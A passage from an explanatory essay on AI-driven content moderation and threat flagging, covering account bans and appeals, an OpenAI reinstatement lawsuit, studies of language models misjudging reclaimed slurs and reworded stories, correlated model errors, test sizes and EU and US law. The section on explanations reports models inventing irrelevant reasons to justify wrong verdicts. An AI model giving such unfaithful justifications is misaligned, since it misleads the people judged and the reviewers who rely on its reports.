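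In the first example, the number of wrongful bans could be anywhere from 30 to 930. The platform could narrow that range by thoroughly reviewing the cases of 100 people chosen at random from the 900 who did not appeal. If it found five wrongful bans, the best estimate would be 45 among the 900, and 75 in total. Allowing for chance, the total would probably be between about 45 and 130. The platform would learn more about its error rate from these 100 reviews than from the appeals, because people choose whether to appeal.

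### The Oversight Board's first account ban

In the Instagram case described earlier, the Oversight Board upheld the ban in June 2026 because it found no sign that the man meant his bullseye images of a journalist figuratively. But it added that its ruling was not a "blanket endorsement" of how Meta bans people.

The case reached the Board through a referral from Meta, not an appeal. The banned man made no statement, and the Board's rules do not let it hear appeals from people who have lost their accounts. Meta also picked a case with unusually clear threats, so the ruling is of little use for predicting how the Board would treat a ban for an ambiguous joke.

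Most of the criticism concerned Meta's process. The Board thought Meta's delay in reviewing the threats was dangerous for the journalist and also unfair to the man, since earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour. There were also more than 750 public comments, mostly from people complaining about their own bans. Some said they had received no explanation, had found no way to appeal, or could not download their own content.

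Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued guiding principles for the industry instead of formal recommendations. Among other things, it asked platforms to:

- explain each ban in detail, including any part played by software or by a government request, and keep the explanation available after the user loses access
- let users give written reasons for an appeal, perhaps with labels such as "satire" or "news reporting"
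- give priority to human review in borderline cases
- publish how many accounts they disable, under which rules, and how many they also report to the police
- share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence

The Board also suggested long but temporary suspensions for some serious violations, to give reviewers an option between a permanent ban and the ordinary strike system. These changes would make bans easier to understand and contest. But the proposed statistics would not show how many bans were wrong, because the Board's list includes neither the results of appeals nor an audit of bans that were never appealed.

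Sharing information about threatening accounts could protect people like the journalist, whom the man harassed through several accounts, but it could also spread mistakes. If one platform wrongly labels someone as dangerous and four others ban them because of the label, that person still has four bans to contest after winning an appeal against the first.

### When software decides the appeal

Many of the people who wrote to the Board believed that software had rejected their appeals, and some said they were refused within moments. The Board acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, but argues that an appeal is not effective if a platform runs "the same decision through the same automated process" and expects a different result.

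If a classifier always gives the same score to the same text, running it again on appeal corrects none of its errors. A language model's answers may vary between runs, so a second run may reverse a few borderline bans, but it will rarely correct a mistake the model makes with confidence. To correct more errors, an appeal needs new information or a different judge.

The user's explanation can give the system new information to check, such as "We were quoting a film." But guilty users can write the same thing, so a model that accepts any plausible story would wrongly restore many accounts. The explanation helps most when the system can compare it with the chat log or the film's script.

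A different model may still inherit the first one's mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* studied language models that look for security flaws in code using an analysis tool. It reports that the models deferred to the tool's evidence, though the degree depended on which way the evidence pointed. A platform that uses a second model for appeals could reduce this risk by withholding the first model's verdict, as it might with a human reviewer.

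Software could still prove more accurate than human reviewers on many appeals. Meta's spokesman said that the company's newer tools make fewer mistakes than its staff, and a model can process a year of messages in seconds, while a hurried moderator may read only one. To test this, a platform could have a panel with the full record decide a set of old appeals, then compare the panel's answers with those of the software and the moderators. European rules require qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints but don't specify how closely, so one person could read every file or approve a thousand refusals in an afternoon.

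### The user OpenAI reinstated

Some appeals wrongly lift a sanction. On August 28, 2025, OpenAI closed the account of a 53-year-old entrepreneur in California for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the same day the company replied that it had carefully reviewed his account and would not reconsider. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, apologised and restored it. These messages appear in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on behalf of his former girlfriend under the name Jane Doe.

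The two reviews reached opposite conclusions within about a day, so at least one was wrong. According to the complaint, the man was already harassing Doe with pseudo-psychological reports that ChatGPT had helped him write. In November she warned OpenAI that he was stalking her. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more. His messages became threats, and in January 2026 police arrested him on charges that included communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

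These are one side's allegations, and Doe's lawyers wrote them without access to the chat logs. The complaint alleges that a member of OpenAI's safety team restored the account even though it contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But the titles come from a screenshot the man sent Doe about four weeks after the reinstatement, so the reviewer may never have seen them. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. The man believed that sleep apnea in pregnant women deprives fetuses of oxygen, and law professor Eugene Volokh guesses in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that the calculation concerned this theory.

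If the chats were about breathing and suffocation, a classifier could have mistaken them for questions about chemical weapons. In that case, the reviewer was right that the man had not broken OpenAI's weapons rule, but nobody asked whether he was a danger to someone. An appeal usually examines only the accusation in the notice, so it can miss other reasons for concern.

This case would appear in any count of reversals as a wrongful ban that OpenAI corrected. The example of 1,000 banned people assumed that the platform decides every appeal correctly. If it sometimes restores dangerous users, the 30 successful appeals do not prove 30 mistakes, and the lower limit of the range falls too.

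OpenAI agreed to suspend the account again on April 9, 2026, after Doe's lawyers contacted the company, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026). Four days later, a judge ordered it to stay suspended until a hearing on May 6. The man was not a party to the case, and the court did not hear from him. OpenAI said that cutting him off entirely might violate his right to free speech, and Volokh agreed that the order raised serious constitutional concerns. The threats against Doe were a strong reason to act quickly, but the court could have heard from the man soon afterwards.

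### What a user, a student and an arrested person can contest

The procedures available after a flag vary greatly by sanction. The table compares those for a suspended user in the European Union with those for a student and an arrested person in the United States.

| | What the person can contest | How soon | With what evidence | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended user | The facts, and whether the ban follows the platform's rules | Internal complaint: no fixed deadline. Outside body: usually 90 days | The platform's reasons and the user's own account, often without the disputed post | Only if a court rules |
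| Student facing a short suspension from a public school | The accusation | Usually before the suspension, or soon after removal if the school sees a danger | The school's explanation of its evidence and the student's own account | The school decides |
| Person arrested without a warrant | The grounds for detention, then the charge itself | A judge usually reviews the grounds within 48 hours; a trial may take months | At first mainly the police's account; later the prosecution's evidence and the defence's own witnesses | Yes |

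Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to reach a decision. That wait may be tolerable for someone who lost a holiday album, but a shop that sells through Instagram could go out of business in that time. Users outside Europe may have less recourse. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, banned users can appeal by email, but the company says only that it "may reassess" its decision.

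In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court required schools to hear a student's side before most short suspensions. The court made an exception for students who pose a danger, and a threat flag is the kind of evidence that leads a school to think a student is dangerous. A hearing also helps only if what the student says can change the outcome. Under the Tennessee school board's reading of the zero-tolerance law, proof that the 13-year-old had been joking could not have changed it.

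An arrested person has the strongest protection, because courts can order a release and the police must obey. For example, after a court found the man whom OpenAI reinstated unfit to stand trial, the state took too long to move him from jail to a psychiatric facility. The criminal court dismissed the charges and released him because the delay violated his constitutional rights. No platform faces a comparable consequence for ignoring a dispute body.

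But the judge's early check is much weaker than a trial. The judge decides only whether the police had probable cause, a far lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and may do so from the police's written account without hearing the arrested person. If that account contains just one alarming sentence and the fact that a safety system detected it, the judge knows little more than the reviewer who saw only the sentence. The arrested person may also spend a night in a cell within the 48 hours allowed for this check.

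A flagged person's best evidence is often the rest of the conversation, which the company or school that raised the flag usually controls. In the Brazilian farmer's case, even the investigators received only his side of the chat, according to his lawyer. A banned user may lose the chat log along with the account and then have to explain a joke without being able to show what came before it.

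## What should an AI system have to show before it judges people?

A large language model that reads the whole chat log may never flag the earlier joke between friends, "I'm going to kill you tomorrow lol", so companies may trust such models with bans and referrals that they would not have left to a toxicity score. Before doing so, companies should measure how often the models are wrong about the people they would be used to judge.

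### Verdicts on reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a good test of whether a model uses context, because the same word can be an insult or a greeting. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory, assuming that the poster belonged to the targeted group.

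The systems agreed with these labels little more often than chance, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on the kappa scale, where 0 means chance-level agreement. A program that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. Nearly every system scored below chance on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

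If a model misreads reclaimed slurs, an operator can try to correct it by adding a rule to the policy. In tests, the added definitions helped some systems but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma, a moderation system, improved from 0.45 to 0.64 on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. But its violation scores fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so the new rule partly worked like a higher threshold and would let more real abuse through. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, expect this kind of problem to persist even as accuracy improves, because a prompt cannot fully control what a model does.

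GPT-4o and Llama 3 are more than two years old, and current models may do much better. Earlier research reviewed in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that models tend to match human judgment in clear cases and do less well in complicated ones. As late as December 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, described training models to expert-level accuracy in real moderation as largely unexplored.

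### The same facts told differently

A model's verdict can also depend on how somebody tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Software rewrote each post without changing the conflict, and four models from 2024 and 2025 judged every version.

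| What changed | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the model judged the same post again | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| One sentence or a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| The layout of the instructions | about 32% |

The last row comes from a smaller sample with equal numbers of each verdict, so it is not strictly comparable with the other rows. Still, changing one trivial detail made little difference beyond the models' ordinary variation, while changing the point of view made a large difference.

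If a school asks a model to judge a fight between two students, the model might blame a student when it reads one account of the fight but not another, even if the student's own account and the deputy head's incident report contain the same facts. Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" made the models tested blame the narrator more, and adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often did too. If models treat appeals the same way, an innocent user could lose his appeal by insisting on his innocence.

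The experiment probably overstates the problem for a simple rule about threats, because family quarrels often have no right answer about who is to blame, and the models chose between five verdicts, some of them similar. Verdicts that varied when a model judged the same post again were more likely to change after rewording. An operator could therefore run every serious case several times, with the facts told in different ways, and send it to a person whenever the verdicts disagree. This would not catch mistakes that a model makes every time.

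### Reasons that fit any verdict

A clear explanation can make a wrong verdict look sound. When the system in *Explain the Flag* (2026) misclassified a text as hate speech or as harmless, its explanations tended to add material, some of it irrelevant, to justify the mistake. Human raters gave these explanations low marks for content but still found them fluent. Some explanations also exaggerated how toxic a text was.

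Chance and Chang found that models repeated the vocabulary of the added definitions whatever their verdict. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which a model answered that no further reasons were needed to call a text toxic, then produced more when the question changed slightly. Such explanations are weak evidence of what led to the verdict.

A deployer can test a model's stated reason for a verdict by changing the fact it mentions and running the case again. If the stated reason is that the user named a victim, the deployer can delete the name. If the model still classifies the message as a threat, the name was not essential to the verdict. The deployer can also change details the explanation leaves out, such as the dialect, to see whether the verdict changes.

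*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends a smaller role for models in hard cases. It reports that their final verdicts may be inconsistent, but that they are very good at finding the problematic part of a text and the relevant policy clause, which helps a human reviewer. The reviewer would still need to see the whole conversation.

### What perfect reading would still miss

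Suppose a company has one million users. In a year, 2,000 of them write something violent, and 200 of those mean it when they write it. Ten users go on to attack somebody. Eight of them are among the 200, and the other two never write about their plans. The table compares software that flags all violent wording with a model that never mistakes a joke, a story or a quotation for a sincere threat.

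| | People flagged | Attackers among them | Precision for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags all violent wording | 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Reads every message perfectly | 200 | 8 | 4% |

The better model flags 1,800 fewer people, so reviewers have ten times as long for each case. But 96% of the people it flags will not attack anyone, because most people who mean a threat when they write it never act on it. Whether they do may depend on later events, such as getting a gun or talking to a friend. Under the costs in the earlier example, which compared a talk, a police visit and an arrest, a 4% chance of an attack justifies only the talk.

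This limit hardly applies to rules about the words themselves. If a platform bans insults, the conversation contains all the information needed to identify one, so better models should help much more with ordinary moderation than with predicting violence.

### One misreading in many places

If a platform, a school and an employer all use the same model, a person whose writing it misreads may get into trouble with all three. Suppose five institutions each judge the same person's writing, and each wrongly flags 1% of innocent people.

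| | Five models with independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged at least once | 4.9% | 1% |
| Innocent people flagged by all five | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| Wrongful flags per 100 innocent people | 5 | 5 |

The shared model makes the same number of mistakes but concentrates them on fewer people. That is worse if banning one person from all five platforms does more harm than banning five people from one platform each. Someone banned from one platform can usually move to another, but not if every platform uses the same model.

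Using different models may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

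The researchers then simulated hiring with real CVs. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. That 20% is not an error rate, because some of these applicants were probably unsuitable. The research did not cover threats, where models might share more or fewer mistakes.

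*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that how much agreement between models counts as too much depends on how independence is defined and which models and questions are chosen. For example, if one wrong answer is very tempting, even people who had never met would tend to choose it, so random guessing is a low standard for comparison.

A shared model can look like the best choice to each institution. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that shared scoring can leave society worse off than less precise but independent evaluators, because its failures occur together. But a vendor that corrects a shared model fixes the mistake everywhere at once.

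Institutions can spread a mistake further by passing on a classifier's flag. A school that receives the label "high risk of violence" from a platform cannot tell whether the label was based on a plan or a song lyric. If the platform sends the messages and their context instead, the school can review them and disagree with the platform's assessment.

### Testing before anyone is punished

A deployer could begin with a silent trial, in which the software runs on real messages for several months but nobody imposes a sanction because of its flags. Staff still respond to apparent emergencies, but they record those cases separately because an intervention may make it hard to tell whether the flag was right. The deployer has to write down what counts as a real case before the trial starts. Otherwise, staff may later count a flag for "planned violence" as correct because the student was sad or rude.

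To measure precision, staff would check a random sample of the flags. Reviewers should see the full conversation without the score, and some of the messages they check should be unflagged, so that they cannot assume the software found something. If 30 of 100 sampled flags are correct, precision is probably between 22% and 40%. The deployer should publish that range and repeat the check once the system is in use, because people and their slang change.

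Using a second language model as the checker is cheaper but risky. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. The deployer would need people to check enough cases to measure how much the judge overstates accuracy.

Finding missed cases requires random checks of unflagged text. Suppose a platform's software correctly flags 7,000 abusive messages and leaves 990,000 messages unflagged. Staff read a random 2,000 of the unflagged messages and find six abusive ones. The best estimate is then about 3,000 missed messages and a sensitivity of 70%, although sampling error means the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 52% to 87%.

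This method fails for planned attacks because they are too rare. A company could instead look up the accounts of people who later committed violence and count how many its software had flagged. But there would be few such people. Even if the software had flagged five out of five, its true sensitivity could be as low as 55%.

Error rates need to be measured separately for each dialect because of the gaps described earlier, and this also takes large samples. Suppose the software flags 5% of 600 harmless messages in African American English (AAE) and 3% of 600 in standard English, or 30 messages against 18. That difference could easily be due to chance. If the rates stayed the same with ten times as many messages, the gap would almost certainly be real, probably between 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points. A vendor who tests a few hundred messages and reports "no significant difference" may have tested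 too few to detect one.

These results apply only to the model version and instructions that the deployer tested. Changing the layout of a prompt can change about a third of verdicts in difficult cases, so a new model or a rewritten prompt needs a new trial.

### Why a rare error needs 300,000 tests

Suppose a vendor promises that its software wrongly flags fewer than one innocent person in 100,000. A test could run the software on n innocent people and fail it if it flags any of them. Software with a false positive rate of q has a (1 − q)^n chance of passing. For the test to be convincing, that chance should be no more than 5% when q is exactly 1 in 100,000. That gives n ≈ 3/q, or about 300,000 people.

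| Rate the vendor wants to rule out | Innocent cases needed with no false flags | Cases needed if there is one false flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The vendor must choose the size of the test in advance. If the true false-flag rate is 1 in 100,000 and the vendor tests ten separate groups, there is a 40% chance that at least one group produces no false flags. Publishing only that group's result would be misleading.

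The cases also have to be independent. Sixty students who write 5,000 messages each produce 300,000 messages, but a test on them could easily miss the kind of student whose horror stories set off the software every week. A vendor that makes a promise about people therefore has to count people rather than messages. No single school has enough students, but a large vendor or an AI company could run the test during a silent trial. Staff would need to investigate only the people the software flagged, because almost all of the 300,000 people tested would be innocent.

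Software that never flags anyone would pass this test, so the vendor also has to measure sensitivity. Even then, passing is not enough to justify a harsh sanction. In the company with one million users and ten attackers, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would still produce ten false flags alongside nine correct ones.

### Data protection law in Europe

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that such decisions are allowed only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or a law authorises them. Safeguards may then include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's side and to challenge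 the decision. Closing a shop's only sales account could well be serious enough for Article 22 to apply, while hiding a single comment probably is not.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

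The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores students for risk, if schools nearly always follow the scores. How often staff disagree with the software would then be relevant evidence in court as well as a measure of automation bias. But the ruling concerned credit, and courts may treat threat scores differently. Police work falls under a separate EU directive, which has a similar rule.

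In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) makes a similar objection. A compromise from April 2026, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the ban and its limited exceptions but would let a company rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. Member states agreed their position on the wider reform in October, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

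### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets stricter duties for uses of AI that it lists as high-risk. Developers must, among other things, state how accurate a system is, check its data for bias and design it so that people can oversee it. The list includes education and law enforcement, but the EU has postponed the duties for both, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

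The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A police force that buys a risk tool in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the duties apply.

The list also has gaps. In education, it covers admissions, grading and detecting cheating in tests, but does not clearly cover software that scans students' emails for threats. In policing, it covers tools police use to assess whether someone will offend. It probably does not cover an AI company that scans its own users' chats and reports some of them, because the company does not act on behalf of the police.

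Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A system that scored people for violence based on their general writing style might break the ban, while one that helped an officer assess a specific threat probably would not.

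Testing for dialect bias may require information about people's ethnicity, which European law protects strictly. The amended Act lets developers and users of AI process this information to detect and correct bias, if other data won't work and they delete the ethnicity data afterwards. For systems that are not high-risk, the Act permits this but does not require it.

The Act does not explicitly require developers to report precision at a realistic base rate, even for high-risk systems. The company in the earlier example could truthfully report that its classifier is 99.9% accurate, even though 99% of the classifier's flags are wrong. Technical standards could close this gap, but they are late, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the duties.

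### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution bars government bodies from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to decide how much process is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. These considerations resemble the decision rule described earlier. A public school that cannot say how often its software is wrong will struggle to show that the risk of a mistake is low.

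Secrecy can also violate due process. In 2017, a federal judge let Houston teachers go to trial over a private company's secret algorithm for scoring their performance, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them fired. The case was about employment and later settled, but a student facing expulsion over a secret risk score could make a similar argument.

These limits bind public schools and the police, even when they use a private vendor's software, but generally not private companies. If Meta bans an American user or OpenAI reports one, the Constitution gives that person no right to a hearing from the company. The user's rights depend mainly on the contract the company wrote and on ordinary law.

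### Should software ever impose the sanction?

One position is that only a person should decide to punish someone. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found weaknesses in language models used as moderators and argues for human oversight. A human moderator can ask what a remark meant and be held responsible for the decision. But human review of everything would be very expensive. At one minute each, reviewing the 1.1 billion fake accounts that Meta acted against in a single quarter would take nearly 40,000 people working full time for that quarter. Victims would also have to wait for protection, unless the software could hide a post while a person decided whether to punish the writer. Human review also achieves little if reviewers approve every flag in a few seconds.

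A second view is that a flag should only ever lead to an offer of help. This suits rare violence, where a list with 1% or 4% of its flags correct can justify a conversation but not an arrest. The people who help must be kept firmly separate from the people who punish, except when there is immediate danger. Tennessee's reporting law made that separation impossible for schools. Help can also do harm, as when an alert in Durham outed a student. And offering help to someone who sends abuse every day does not protect the people they abuse.

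Others would let software impose sanctions wherever it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Meta's claim that its new tools make 13% fewer errors than its staff is an argument of this kind. If the claim holds for a particular sanction, insisting on human decisions means accepting more wrongful bans. But an average can hide a worse result for some users. Suppose human reviewers ban 3% of the innocent users whose posts they review, and software bans only 2%. Among dialect speakers, who make up a tenth of these users, the software could still double the rate, from 4% to 8%.

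For spam, insults and other common offences, a platform can compare the software with people by running the panel test described earlier for appeals on several thousand cases. If the software makes fewer mistakes than people do in every large group of users, it seems reasonable to let it hide posts or impose short suspensions, provided that a person hears any appeal. Permanent bans need stronger evidence because an appeal may come too late to save a user's business.

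For planned violence, the error rates of both the software and the human reviewers are currently unknown, so nobody can compare them. Attacks are too rare, and interventions hide what would have happened. Anyone who accepts automated sanctions only where they have proved more accurate than people must therefore reject automatic referrals to the police for now. In these cases, they would do much the same as someone who uses flags only to offer help and has a person decide whether the danger is immediate enough to call the police.
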